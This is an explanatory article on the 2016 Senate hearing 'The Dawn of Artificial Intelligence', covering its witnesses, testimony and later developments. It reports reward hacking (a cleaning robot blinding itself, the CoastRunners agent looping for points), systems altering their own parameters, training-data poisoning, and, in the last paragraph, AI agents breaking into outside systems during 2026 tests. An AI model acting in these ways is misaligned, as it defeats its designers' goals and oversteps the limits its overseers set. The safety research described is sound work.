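# "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence": the Senate hearing of 30 November 2016

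## Why the hearing was held and who took part

On the afternoon of Wednesday 30 November 2016, a subcommittee of the United States Senate held a hearing on artificial intelligence (AI) titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, chaired it. Four people testified: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, Greg Brockman of the research company OpenAI, and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), the Senate Commerce Committee promised "a broad overview of the state of artificial intelligence", including its policy implications and effects on commerce. The committee published the printed record as *The dawn of artificial intelligence* (2017).

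Senate committees and their subcommittees hold hearings to collect information. Senators invite witnesses, who submit written statements for the record, usually longer than their spoken remarks, and take questions. The senators do not vote on legislation at a hearing. A bill needs its own committee session, then a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature, and a different committee, Appropriations, handles funding for federal research. A hearing can therefore put claims on the public record and help prepare a bill, but it cannot make a company or an agency change what it does. This hearing was routine business for the Senate. The Congressional Record's *Authority for Committees to Meet* (2016) shows that the Senate authorized it in a batch of five committee meetings. Another of the five, on guardians who defraud older Americans, began at the same time.

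The Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness, part of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, held the hearing. According to the Commerce Committee's *Space, Science, and Competitiveness*, the subcommittee dealt with science and engineering research policy, standards and measurement, and civil space policy. It also oversaw five agencies, including NASA, the National Science Foundation (which pays for much of the computer science in American universities) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Its six Republicans were Cruz, Marco Rubio, Jerry Moran, Dan Sullivan, Cory Gardner and Steve Daines, and its five Democrats were Gary Peters, Edward Markey, Cory Booker, Tom Udall and Brian Schatz. At least two senators not on that list also took part: John Thune, who chaired the full committee, and Bill Nelson, its senior Democrat.

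### The occasion

Two documents that OSTP released on 12 October 2016 gave the committee its immediate reason to meet. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* made 23 policy recommendations, and an accompanying strategic plan set priorities for federally funded AI research. The committee named both documents in its announcement, and Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) described the hearing as a follow-up to the report. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman based several of his requests on the two documents. He took his figure for federal AI spending from the research plan and supported OSTP's advice that officials closely monitor how fast particular AI technologies were advancing.

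Between the report and the hearing, Donald Trump won the presidential election of 8 November. The timing of the hearing was therefore rather odd. The administration behind the 23 recommendations had about seven weeks left in office, and the Congress asking about them would end in early January, so any action would fall to a new administration and a new Congress. At the hearing, Nelson reminded the witnesses that "the loss of jobs was a big topic" in the campaign and that truck drivers might not want to retrain for work on a computer, as Riley reported in *Congress Wonders What'll Happen When the Robots Take Our Jobs*.

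The senators wanted an explanation of a field that had existed for sixty years and had recently begun to move fast. Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, went back to the founding proposal of 1955, which expressed the hope that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer. Most of the recent progress came from machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each layer is a large set of interconnected variables, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and training on examples adjusts those variables until the network gives the right answer most of the time. The technique was decades old, but according to Horvitz it began to work well once there was enough data to train on, helped by cheaper storage and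 faster computers. Brockman dated the boom to 2012, when a team of academics used a neural network to win ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. By late 2016 deep networks were used in speech recognition, face recognition, live translation in Skype and the cameras that helped to steer Tesla's cars. All of these were narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task. General AI, which could do many kinds of task and cope with new ones, did not yet exist, though Brockman wrote that the field was already moving towards it, and Moore (2016) thought that deep learning created the potential to reach it.

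### The witnesses

Horvitz directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, Washington. He was also interim co-chair of the Partnership on AI, which technology companies had formed that year to work on the ethical questions their products raised. The committee listed his Partnership post first, but he said at the start that he was speaking in his role at Microsoft.

Moore was dean of the School of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon, where by his count well over 100 faculty and 1,000 students were involved in AI research and education. He had previously been a vice president at Google, responsible for machine learning. He could therefore describe from both sides how universities and companies compete for AI researchers, and he made this his main theme.

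Brockman was co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, which was then not quite a year old. He described it as a non-profit whose mission was to build safe, advanced AI and ensure that everyone shared in the benefits, and said its chairmen were Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Musk was not in the room, but senators brought him up more than once. Nelson cited his forecast that robots would take many jobs, and Cruz cited his warnings about AI itself.

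Chien supervised the AI group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. He was the only witness from a federal laboratory and a natural choice because the subcommittee oversaw NASA.

All four witnesses either built AI systems or ran institutions that did, so they were good guides to the state of the technology but less good on its economic effects, which several senators cared about at least as much. Moore acknowledged this in his written statement: "I am not an economist by training." The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) reported that every witness wanted the government to spend more on AI research, and most of them worked in places that could expect to receive some of that money. They may well have been right, but the panel included no one to argue against more spending.

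The committee had planned to hear a fifth witness, Andrew Futreal, a professor of genomic medicine at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. He did not speak, though the surviving documents could easily give the impression that he did. The committee named him in its announcement, dated eight days before the hearing, and Cruz's office still counted him among five invited witnesses in its release on the day. His written statement, on the committee's website, thanks the members for the chance to testify "before you today".

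Futreal almost certainly did not testify. *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*, published that day by the Computing Research Association, an association of computing departments and laboratories, lists four witnesses. Route Fifty, a news site for state and local officials, also counted four. Engadget described the witnesses in order, with Brockman third, where the announcement had placed Futreal, and Chien last. Futreal could not have testified at a later session, since the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2016) records that the subcommittee concluded its hearing that same day. The committee had marked its witness list "subject to change", and none of these accounts explains why it changed.

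Futreal would have been the only practising medical researcher at the hearing. He had written that medical AI was hard to build because hospitals kept patient data in systems that existed mainly for billing and could not exchange records, and because the most useful details were in doctors' dictated notes. He had also described an attempt at MD Anderson to train IBM's Watson system to recommend treatments, which his colleagues were then evaluating on lung cancer. In his absence, Horvitz made most of the case for AI in medicine.

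### The opening statements

Cruz opened by placing AI in a line with the Industrial Revolution, Henry Ford's moving assembly line, aviation and the internet, according to the text reproduced in the Office of Senator Ted Cruz's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. He also reported a view that the internet might one day be remembered chiefly as the groundwork for AI. His examples of "more recent breakthroughs" included speech recognition and self-driving cars, which belonged to the current wave, but also the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which was nineteen years old and relied far more on fast search and hand-built rules than on machine learning.

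He based his account of AI's economic promise on two forecasts. Accenture, a consulting firm, had predicted in 2016 that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035 and raise labour productivity by up to 40 per cent. Forrester, a market research firm, expected investment in AI to grow by more than 300 per cent in 2017. Both firms sold advice to companies that were deciding whether to buy such technology, so neither was disinterested. Brockman also cited the Accenture forecast, and Moore mentioned economists who expected AI to add perhaps two percentage points to annual growth by 2035. Engadget's reporter left out "up to" and gave Accenture's productivity figure as 40 per cent.

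Cruz spent less time on the difficulties. He said Congress would have to consider privacy, and he mentioned the workplace mainly as a source of new opportunities. His sharpest warning was about other countries. He said the United States led in AI but could soon lose that lead, and that ceding it to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" would put the country at a technological disadvantage and might harm its security. He quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article on the ambitions of Chinese internet companies but offered no evidence about Russia. His concern about foreign competition shaped much of what the witnesses went on to ask for.

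He then yielded to Peters, a Michigan Democrat and the subcommittee's ranking member, meaning its senior senator from the minority party. According to press accounts, Peters said that about 35,000 people a year died on American roads and that human error was behind 94 per cent of those deaths. He also argued that Congress had to work out both immediate and longer-term measures so that American workers were "not left behind".

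Mark Rosekind, who headed the federal road safety agency, had given the safety figures to another Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier, on 16 November, with slightly different wording: 35,092 people died in 2015, and 94 per cent of *crashes* could be "tied back to human choice or error". The percentage measures how often human error is involved in crashes. It does not show that software would have avoided those crashes, or that it would have caused none of its own. Showing that would require records of automated cars on real roads, which hardly existed in 2016. For a senator from Michigan, safety and jobs also conflicted, because technology that saved drivers' lives might also put them out of work.

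### The claim to be first

Cruz said in his prepared text that this was "the first congressional hearing on artificial intelligence". His office more carefully called it the first hearing "focused solely" on AI. Cruz seems to have been less sure at the hearing itself, where the Computing Research Association reported him saying he thought it was the first. The Register called it the first Senate hearing on the subject, Riley called it the first by any congressional committee, and Route Fifty wrote only that it "was billed as" the first.

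The qualifier "focused solely" matters because Congress had discussed AI several times that year under other headings. In March, the parent committee of Cruz's subcommittee held a hearing on automated vehicles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's later *Thune and Peters Announce Joint Effort on Self-Driving Vehicles*. The closest precedent was the Joint Economic Committee's hearing of 25 May on how automation would affect jobs, recorded in *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016). Andrew McAfee, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, testified that AI, deep learning and machine learning were among the forces that would continue to hollow out the middle class. The other witnesses were a labour economist and the editor of a journal on the ethics of technology, and Cruz's panel had no one from either field. Peters spoke at the May hearing and was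 already making the same two points, about lives saved and jobs lost. Cruz was also a member of the committee, but the record does not list him among the senators present.

In September a House subcommittee held a hearing on robots, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Disrupter Series* (2016). AI came up in passing, when Representative Joseph Kennedy of Massachusetts asked what it meant that robotics and AI were advancing faster than experts had expected. The hearing at which Rosekind testified, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *The Automated and Self-Driving Vehicle Revolution* (2016), covered who should regulate self-driving cars and what would happen to the more than four million Americans who drove for a living. Daines, who sat on Cruz's subcommittee, attended it. Both hearings dealt with AI as part of another subject, and neither was meant to examine the technology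 as a whole. The narrow version of the claim therefore holds up against the other hearings of 2016.

An earlier hearing is harder to rule out in the 1980s. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a state programme to build computers designed for AI, which caused alarm in Washington. The Defense Department started a large AI programme the next year. Congress funded that programme, so its members must have heard something about AI from the officials who wanted the money. Committees of that period may not have given a whole hearing to AI, but there is no sign in Cruz's release or the committee's announcement that anybody had checked. The "first ever" claim is plausible but unproven.

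Cruz also predicted that the hearing would not be the last, which is easier to confirm. Another subcommittee of the same committee held a hearing on machine learning and AI on 12 December 2017, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019).

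## What the witnesses said AI could do

### The inflection point

The witnesses agreed that AI had passed an "inflection point" and was improving and spreading much faster than before. Horvitz dated the change to the previous decade and Moore (2016) to the previous five years. The first reason both gave was that people had moved much of their commerce, science and conversation onto the web, which gave machine-learning programs far more data to learn from. Moore cited an estimate that the world's digital data came to about 1.3 trillion gigabytes.

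Horvitz's other causes were greater computing power and better methods. Besides neural networks, the methods included ways of combining logical rules with probabilities, which researchers had developed over thirty years so that a program could make sensible decisions with incomplete information. Moore named just one other breakthrough, deep learning, and treated computing power as groundwork.

He may have underrated computing power. When he testified again in June 2018, to two House subcommittees, he put much more weight on it. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he said that the amount of computation in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months, for a total increase of 300,000-fold. The usual improvement in computer chips would have given a 12-fold increase. He described the period as six years, but both totals fit a little over five. Newer systems also depended less on conventional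 datasets, because they could learn from unlabelled text or produce their own practice material in simulations.

Horvitz was wary of the idea that AI advances in sudden leaps. He wrote that famous victories such as Deep Blue's gave that impression, while much of the useful work went unnoticed. His example was the Postal Service, which in the 1990s adopted software to read handwritten addresses. By 2016, faster versions of the system were sorting more than 25 billion letters a year, with estimated savings of hundreds of millions of dollars.

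### Moore's layers

Moore described AI as a stack of layers, each depending on those below it. Hardware is at the bottom, and above it is the software that stores and processes large amounts of data. The third layer is machine learning, which finds patterns in the data. The fourth is modelling, which uses those patterns to predict how a real system, such as a farm, a city or a living thing, will behave. The last is decision support, which assembles the facts, diagnoses the situation and compares possible actions.

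One of his examples was the customs service, which has to choose which cargo to inspect. The lower layers might hold years of shipping records, and machine learning might find that certain combinations of route, sender and goods often went with smuggling. A model would then give each new container a probability, and the decision-support software would recommend which containers to open. Even a good learning method cannot make up for bad records. Futreal's complaint about hospital systems that could not exchange data also concerned a problem in the lower layers.

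Moore divided the uses of AI into two groups, autonomous systems and "cognitive assistants". A system has to be autonomous when it cannot wait for a person to decide, as with a car that has half a second to avoid a collision or a group of satellites that has lost contact with the ground. Cognitive assistants work alongside someone, like a phone that gives directions to the dentist or a robot arm that a person with a spinal cord injury controls from a wheelchair. Moore expected close work with humans to be "a dominant pattern of AI deployment".

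His examples of autonomy were all cases where nobody could step in quickly enough. That was a reasonable way to draw the line in 2016, but it left out a reason for autonomy that later became common, which is that supervising every step takes up the time the software was meant to save.

### Who gets extra care

Horvitz called AI "a sleeping giant for healthcare", and one of his main examples was hospital readmission. In a study of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, about 20 per cent of patients who left hospital in 2004 returned within 30 days, and 35 per cent returned within 90 days. These readmissions cost an estimated $17.4 billion that year.

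A hospital can try to prevent readmissions with extra care after discharge, such as nurse calls or home visits, but it usually can't afford this for everyone. A program trained on past records can estimate each new patient's risk of returning. The hospital can then spend its money on the patients at high risk.

An example with invented numbers shows how the prediction turns into a decision. Suppose extra care costs $900 per patient and prevents 30 per cent of readmissions, each of which costs $10,000. For a patient whose risk of readmission is *p*, the care saves on average *p* × 0.30 × $10,000, or $3,000 × *p*, which exceeds $900 only when *p* is above 30 per cent. The expected saving is $1,350 for a patient with a 45 per cent risk, which is more than the care costs, but only $300 for a patient with a 10 per cent risk.

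Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients would return without extra care. Suppose also that the program picks out 200 patients with a predicted risk above 30 per cent, and that half of them would return.

| Who gets extra care (invented numbers) | Cost of care | Readmissions prevented | Saving | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 patients | $900,000 | 60 | $600,000 | $300,000 loss |
| 200 patients chosen at random | $180,000 | 12 | $120,000 | $60,000 loss |
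| The 200 with the highest predicted risk | $180,000 | 30 | $300,000 | $120,000 gain |

The calculation counts only money, and a hospital might well pay to spare people a second stay. Its weakest assumption is that extra care works equally well for everyone. The program predicts who will come back, but those may not be the patients a nurse's visit would help. Some of the sickest patients will return whatever the hospital does, and if the program mostly finds those, the gain disappears. A hospital would have to give the extra care to some high-risk patients and not to others, then compare the results, to find out whether it helps them.

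Horvitz made a more limited claim. He wrote that studies had shown that programs could identify high-risk patients, and that hospitals *could* use the predictions to direct their care. He cited a 2014 paper he had co-written. He also listed "causal discovery", or methods for identifying causes, as one direction for further research.

He was bolder about medical mistakes, writing that software that noticed departures from good practice could save tens of thousands of hospital patients a year. The estimates he cited for deaths from preventable errors ran from nearly 100,000 a year to more than 400,000, and his own figure of nearly 1,000 a day was towards the top of that range. The estimates varied so widely that nobody could say with much confidence how many of these deaths AI would prevent.

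### Fewer injuries on the road

On road safety, Horvitz cited an estimate from a 2012 paper by Kusano and Gabler that automatic warnings and braking could reduce serious injuries in rear-end collisions by "nearly 50 percent". The estimate covers only that type of crash. Horvitz said failures to stop accounted for nearly 20 per cent of all car accidents.

By 2026, cars with no driver at all had a long record. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has published its own analyses of that record, which show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

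Horvitz estimated serious injuries in rear-end collisions when software helps a human driver, while Waymo counts injury crashes in general, in cars with no human driver. Waymo's record therefore doesn't show that his forecast came true. It is more relevant to another of his claims, that automated cars would make roads safer.

### Describing a stranger from a voice

Moore also cited a team at Carnegie Mellon, led by Rita Singh, that was using machine learning to describe people's appearance, background and surroundings "entirely from their voice". The team had worked with Coast Guard investigators to analyse scores of hoax distress calls, and had described the callers, their locations and their equipment. Moore said the descriptions were accurate enough "to enable significant success in the investigative process". The team hoped eventually to build physically accurate holograms of people from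 their voices.

Some of this is quite believable. A recording picks up echoes, engine noise and the distortion of a particular radio, which can help identify where a call came from and what equipment the caller used. A voice is also a good indication of someone's sex and a rougher one of their age. Appearance is much harder to infer, since two men of very different height and build can sound alike. Moore did not say how often the method was wrong, how many callers the Coast Guard had found or how closely they matched their descriptions, so "significant success" could mean a string of arrests or a few useful leads.

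Later work gives some reason for caution. In *Speech2Face* (2019), Oh, Dekel and colleagues trained a neural network on a very large collection of online videos to produce a picture of a speaker's face from a short recording. They warned that it would produce average-looking faces with features that tend to go with a voice, not images of specific individuals. An investigator could use such a picture to narrow a search, but could suspect the wrong person if they took it for a likeness.

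### Spacecraft that choose what to look at

Chien told the senators about a satellite that had been observing the Earth under AI control for a dozen years, and about Mars rovers that use AI to navigate, Engadget reported. The satellite was Earth Observing-1, and its software came from Chien's group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL).

A conventional satellite photographs targets that people on the ground have chosen. If a picture shows an erupting volcano, the satellite may be far away by the time anyone notices. The software on Earth Observing-1 analysed images on board for signs of change, such as volcanic heat or melting ice, and could revise the satellite's schedule to take another look. According to the news archive of JPL's AI group, in 2004 it detected activity at Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, without human involvement. The next year, after being trained to tell snow,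 ice and water apart, it tracked the spring thaw in the Northern Hemisphere. This work came well before the deep-learning boom that the other witnesses described.

According to a 2005 NASA award listed in JPL's profile of Chien, the software raised a spacecraft's scientific return "by two orders of magnitude", or a hundredfold. Prize citations tend to be generous, and this one does not define scientific return. But a large gain is plausible, because most pictures of a quiet volcano are of little use to someone studying eruptions.

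Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, and a rover may have to wait until the next day for new instructions. In July 2016, a few months before the hearing, JPL announced that the Curiosity rover could choose targets for its laser, which vaporises a speck of rock so that an instrument can analyse it. The software, called AEGIS, searches the rover's images for the kind of rocks scientists have asked for and aims the laser. It helped Curiosity hit dozens of targets in about a year. Scientists still decided what was worth looking for. In a 2017 JPL release, *How do you get a robot to recognize a surprise?*, Chien's colleague Kiri Wagstaff expected "a strong role for high-level human direction" for the foreseeable future.

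In July 2025 JPL tested a successor to these ideas on a small satellite called CogniSAT-6. The software could decide within 90 seconds where and when to make an observation, with no human involved. On 8 December 2025 a different kind of AI supplied a route for the Perseverance rover on Mars, according to Mercer (2026), in *AI for Science*. It was a vision-language model, a generative system that works with both pictures and text. Chien had told SpaceNews in April 2025 that "we need to change," as he thought space agencies and companies were adopting AI too slowly.

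### Narrow and general AI

Apart from that last model, the systems in these examples were narrow. In Brockman's words, such systems "typically do one thing extremely well", while general ones would "contain suites of different capabilities" and "improvise new solutions when they run into trouble". Moore, who called the systems of the day "idiot savants" at the hearing, drew much the same distinction.

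Neither definition required a machine to be as good as a person. By June 2018 Brockman was using a far more demanding one, telling the House that OpenAI's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". His examples of such work were starting companies, making business deals and writing books. A system could easily be general in the 2016 sense, by doing many things passably and coping with surprises, and still fall well short of AGI in the 2018 sense. Any judgement of Brockman's forecasts depends on which definition he had in mind.

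### Ten to a hundred years

Brockman compared the development of AI to that of the integrated circuit and said the field was still at "vacuum-tube level", according to the Computing Research Association. Vacuum tubes were the bulky, unreliable switches in the first electronic computers, and engineers had to invent the transistor before they could put many components on one chip. The comparison suggests that AI still lacked some of its basic parts. Brockman also thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", The Register reported. That range, from 2026 to 2116, mainly expressed his uncertainty.

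Nineteen months later he gave the House a different account. He said that the neural networks behind current AI were a single idea, in a form that dated from the 1980s, and that they kept improving as computers grew faster. This is hard to reconcile with the vacuum tube comparison, because it suggests that the field might already have its main component and need only much more of it. He expected computing power for AI to keep growing quickly for at least five years. He did not know whether that growth, together with better algorithms, would be enough for AGI, but said "we can't confidently rule it out" (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018).

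Others at that hearing were more doubtful. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which carries out audits and investigations for Congress, thought general AI was unlikely "for decades if at all". He defined it as intelligence that matches or exceeds that of humans. Barbara Comstock, who chaired the hearing, also said it was decades away.

Brockman opened his 2018 testimony with OpenAI Five, a system that could play the video game Dota 2 at a semi-professional level. He only briefly mentioned a language model trained on about 7,000 books. That model was the first GPT, the predecessor of OpenAI's later language models.

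The evaluator METR tracks the progress of such models by the length of the tasks they can finish. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and looks for the longest tasks a model can complete at least half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and later models have managed much longer tasks. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of work.

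A single model can now write software, translate, summarise a contract and answer questions about a photograph, tasks that each needed a separate system in 2016.

Current AI systems handle many kinds of task and often find another way when their first attempt fails, so general AI exists by the definitions that Brockman and Moore gave the Senate. It arrived at or before the early end of Brockman's range. His 2018 definition requires AI to do most work better than people, and nobody has yet shown that current models do.

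## What the witnesses said could go wrong

### Skynet and the demon

Cruz raised the subject of danger by joking about the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network called Skynet attacks humanity. According to Route Fifty, he asked the panel, "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" He also asked whether Elon Musk was right to fear that AI researchers were "summoning the demon", a phrase Musk had used in 2014. The question was awkward for Brockman because Musk was co-chairman of his company.

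Horvitz answered that there was a lot of hype about AI, especially in Hollywood, and that current technology came nowhere near Skynet's abilities. He still thought it useful to imagine bad outcomes to prevent them, according to the Computing Research Association, and one problem he wanted people to work on early was how to stop systems from changing their own programming.

Moore called current systems "idiot savants" because, as The Register quoted him, "they are only able to search the space we prescribe really well". A chess program, for example, examines possible moves far better than any person, but it cannot consider tampering with its opponent's clock. Brockman, who thought general AI was at least ten years away, preferred to work on questions that researchers could already answer, because the answers would help with later problems such as job losses. He thought "the biggest risk" was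 that AI research would lose its openness.

Together, these answers make the case that there is no imminent danger but that work on safety should start now. Current systems are narrow and work within limits that people set, whereas a machine that threatened humanity would have to plan across many kinds of task and cope with people who tried to stop it. However, safety methods take years to develop and are hard to add to a technology already in wide use.

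Only the claim that AI was narrow depended on the state of the technology in 2016. Once AI became more general, the panel's reason for calm no longer applied, and its reason for starting early grew stronger.

In his written statement, Brockman supported the early start by comparing AI with the internet. Engineers had built the internet with security "as an afterthought", he wrote, and companies such as the retailer Target were still suffering the consequences. Target was a poor example, because the thieves who broke into its network in 2013 used login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Email would have been a better example. Its designers gave it no reliable way to check who had sent a message, and engineers have spent decades adding partial checks.

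### Machines outside the laboratory

Most of the dangers Horvitz described in his written statement did not require general AI. He expected companies and governments to use AI more and more in areas where mistakes could kill people, such as cars, surgery, commercial aircraft and weapons.

No test covers every situation. Horvitz wrote that systems from a laboratory or test track "can be surprised by unexpected situations in the open world". This had already happened in May 2016, when a Tesla in Florida, steering itself with the company's Autopilot software, drove into a lorry crossing the road and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla said that neither the driver nor the software had noticed the lorry's white side against a bright sky.

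The same crash illustrates Horvitz's concern about handovers between machines and people. Someone who watches a machine work well for half an hour tends to stop paying attention, and is then not ready to step in. Federal investigators found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. Horvitz wanted systems that took account of a person's attention, explained their actions and made sure the person understood the situation before handing over control.

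Horvitz also reported fears that smart systems might "shift their own operating parameters and machinery". Engineers approve a particular version of a system, and if it can rewrite itself, it may remove the limit they checked. He did not estimate how likely this was.

He named several remedies, including verification and monitoring. Verification means proving mathematically that a program will stay within some limit, for instance that a lift's doors will never open between floors. Monitoring means checking a system's behaviour while it runs, so that something can intervene if it goes wrong. Horvitz wrote that such methods could keep the chance of failure below a level chosen in advance.

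As an example with invented numbers, suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle, and the errors of its distance sensor follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The sensor then overestimates the distance by more than 3.09 standard deviations in only about one reading in a thousand. If the engineers accept that risk, they can make the car brake whenever the sensor reads less than 2 + 3.09 × 0.5, or about 3.55 metres. But if a bright sky hides a lorry completely, the errors no longer follow the bell curve and the guarantee fails. Horvitz said explicitly that the assumptions about the world have to hold.

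Fail-safe design deals with failures that nobody foresaw. Train brakes, for example, come on automatically when they lose the air pressure that holds them off. A safe state is harder to find for a self-driving car, because stopping abruptly on a motorway is also dangerous.

Moore raised a problem for most of these remedies, writing that traditional verification was "not fully applicable to systems that learn and continually improve". A proof or test applies to the program as it was when checked, and further training changes it. He wanted researchers to develop "a science of safety, dependability, and trust" for AI.

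### The cleaning robot

When discussing unintended actions, Horvitz and Brockman both cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which was then five months old. The paper set out five ways a machine-learning system could cause an accident and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

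| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision, because it earns its reward when it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone, because it cannot ask people about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try out a new mopping technique on an electrical socket |
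| Distributional shift | Clean a factory the way it learned to clean an office, and hurt someone |

Until then, much of the public discussion had been about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought such extreme scenarios led to needless speculation. They described the same kinds of mistake in existing systems, so that researchers could run experiments on them.

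They also showed why some obvious solutions fail. To prevent side effects, a designer might subtract a penalty for changing the room, so that the robot maximises

*R* − *λ* × *d*(*s*, *s*₀),

where *R* is the reward for cleaning, *d*(*s*, *s*₀) is the difference between the room's present state and its starting state, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. But *d* also grows when other people change the room. If someone moved a chair, the robot would have a reason to move it back. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That solves the problem of the chair, but doing nothing can itself be dangerous, for instance when the robot is holding a heavy box.

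Three weeks after the hearing, OpenAI described what became a well-known real example of reward hacking. It had trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets over and over, which scored more than finishing the race. Writers on AI safety still used the example years later, as in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the five problems, but notes that later researchers had widened "safety" to include monitoring and effects on society.

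### Bias, secrecy and blame

A system can also do harm while working as its designers intended. Horvitz gave the example of bail, where some judges were using models trained on past cases to help decide whom to release before trial. He thought this could improve people's lives and save money, but he warned that the data might "encode and amplify" existing biases.

Suppose 20 per cent of the people released in each of two districts commit another offence. Police catch half of these offenders in the first district but only a quarter in the second, where there are fewer patrols. The recorded rearrest rates are therefore 10 per cent and 5 per cent. A program that learns from these records will rate people from the first district as twice as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Horvitz listed other causes of bias, including old data and applying a model to people unlike those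 it had learned from.

Bias is harder to spot when nobody can see how a system works. A deep network's answer depends on a huge set of numbers at once, none of which is a reason a judge could examine. Horvitz told the senators that users would want to know why a system had made a recommendation. A simple formula can be just as opaque if its owner keeps it secret.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaigning group in Washington, went further than the witnesses in a letter to the subcommittee. It asked for "algorithmic transparency", the principle that people should be able to find out how an automated system reached a decision about them. Horvitz had written that transparency "may be especially important in applications in governance", but he looked to research and best practices to achieve it.

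A Wisconsin case shows why EPIC wanted more. Eric Loomis argued that he could not properly challenge his prison sentence because the judge had considered a risk score from software whose maker kept its workings secret. The state's supreme court ruled against him in July 2016. The US Supreme Court then declined to hear the case, according to EPIC's *Supreme Court Won't Review Ruling on Secretive Sentencing Algorithms* (2017).

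In 2020 Californians voted on a plan to replace cash bail with mandatory risk-assessment tools. EPIC reported that 56 per cent voted against it. The bail industry had campaigned hard against the plan, so the vote was not just a judgement on the software.

*Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024) argues that "nothing will be lost in performance" if the law requires tools that predict behaviour to be transparent, although people often defend opaque models as more accurate. If the paper is right, courts could refuse to use secret or unexplainable scores without losing accuracy. The argument does not extend to large language models, which are much harder to explain.

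Liability was also unsettled, and Horvitz asked, "Who is responsible for what?" After an accident, a court usually asks who failed to take reasonable care. With a self-driving car, the manufacturer may not have written the rule that failed, because the software learned it from data. The owner may have trusted the car to drive, and another company may have supplied the sensor. Engadget reported a worry that disputes between carmakers, insurers and the public could delay the technology.

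Horvitz was concerned that programs could infer private facts from "seemingly innocuous data". A list of someone's purchases might reveal an illness they had told nobody about. One protection he mentioned was adding random noise to the data. In a simple version, each person in a survey secretly tosses a coin. They answer truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If a share *p* of people would truthfully say "yes", the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.5*p* + 0.25. A result of 40 per cent therefore implies that *p* is about 30 per cent, but no single answer shows for certain what that person's truthful answer would be. The noise makes the estimate less precise, so the method works better for large groups than for small ones.

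Horvitz also warned that someone could build a system to influence people's beliefs and behaviour without their noticing. Such a system might try many messages, learn which ones worked on which people, and show each person only the most effective ones. Cruz's presidential campaign had already hired Cambridge Analytica, a firm that claimed to tailor messages to voters' personalities, though it is doubtful that its methods worked well.

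Attackers could also corrupt the data a system learned from. If they sent a spam filter enough junk messages labelled "wanted", it would start letting junk through. Microsoft had a related problem in March 2016, when it released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. Horvitz did not mention this in his statement. Moore warned the senators more generally that AI was "available to the bad guys too".

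### Jobs

Nelson brought up "the replacement of jobs". Citing Musk's forecast, he worried that people would "have to depend on the government in order to have a living", according to Futurism's *The Dawn of AI* (2016). Horvitz had written that there was "an urgent need for training and re-training" and warned that without it the income gap would probably widen. He pointed to more than 5 million unfilled jobs in the United States and an estimate that manufacturers might fail to fill 2 million over the next decade. But Nelson's point about truck drivers was that vacancies only help people who can take them.

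Moore thought most workers would need to be comfortable with advanced machines and data, but would not need a computer science degree. He cited a Forrester forecast that AI would eliminate 6 per cent of American jobs within five years. Job losses on that scale were not visible by early 2020, when unemployment was about 3.5 per cent, close to its lowest in fifty years.

The mass unemployment that Nelson feared has not happened as of 2026, but economists disagree about whether AI is making it harder for young people to find work. If it is, Horvitz's plan to prepare people for jobs in computing has a problem, because software development is now among the occupations most exposed to AI. Retraining experienced workers also does little for graduates who cannot get a first job.

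### The danger ten years on

In 2026, AI agents from several leading companies broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. Those systems were outside the space anyone had prescribed for the agents to search, to use Moore's phrase.

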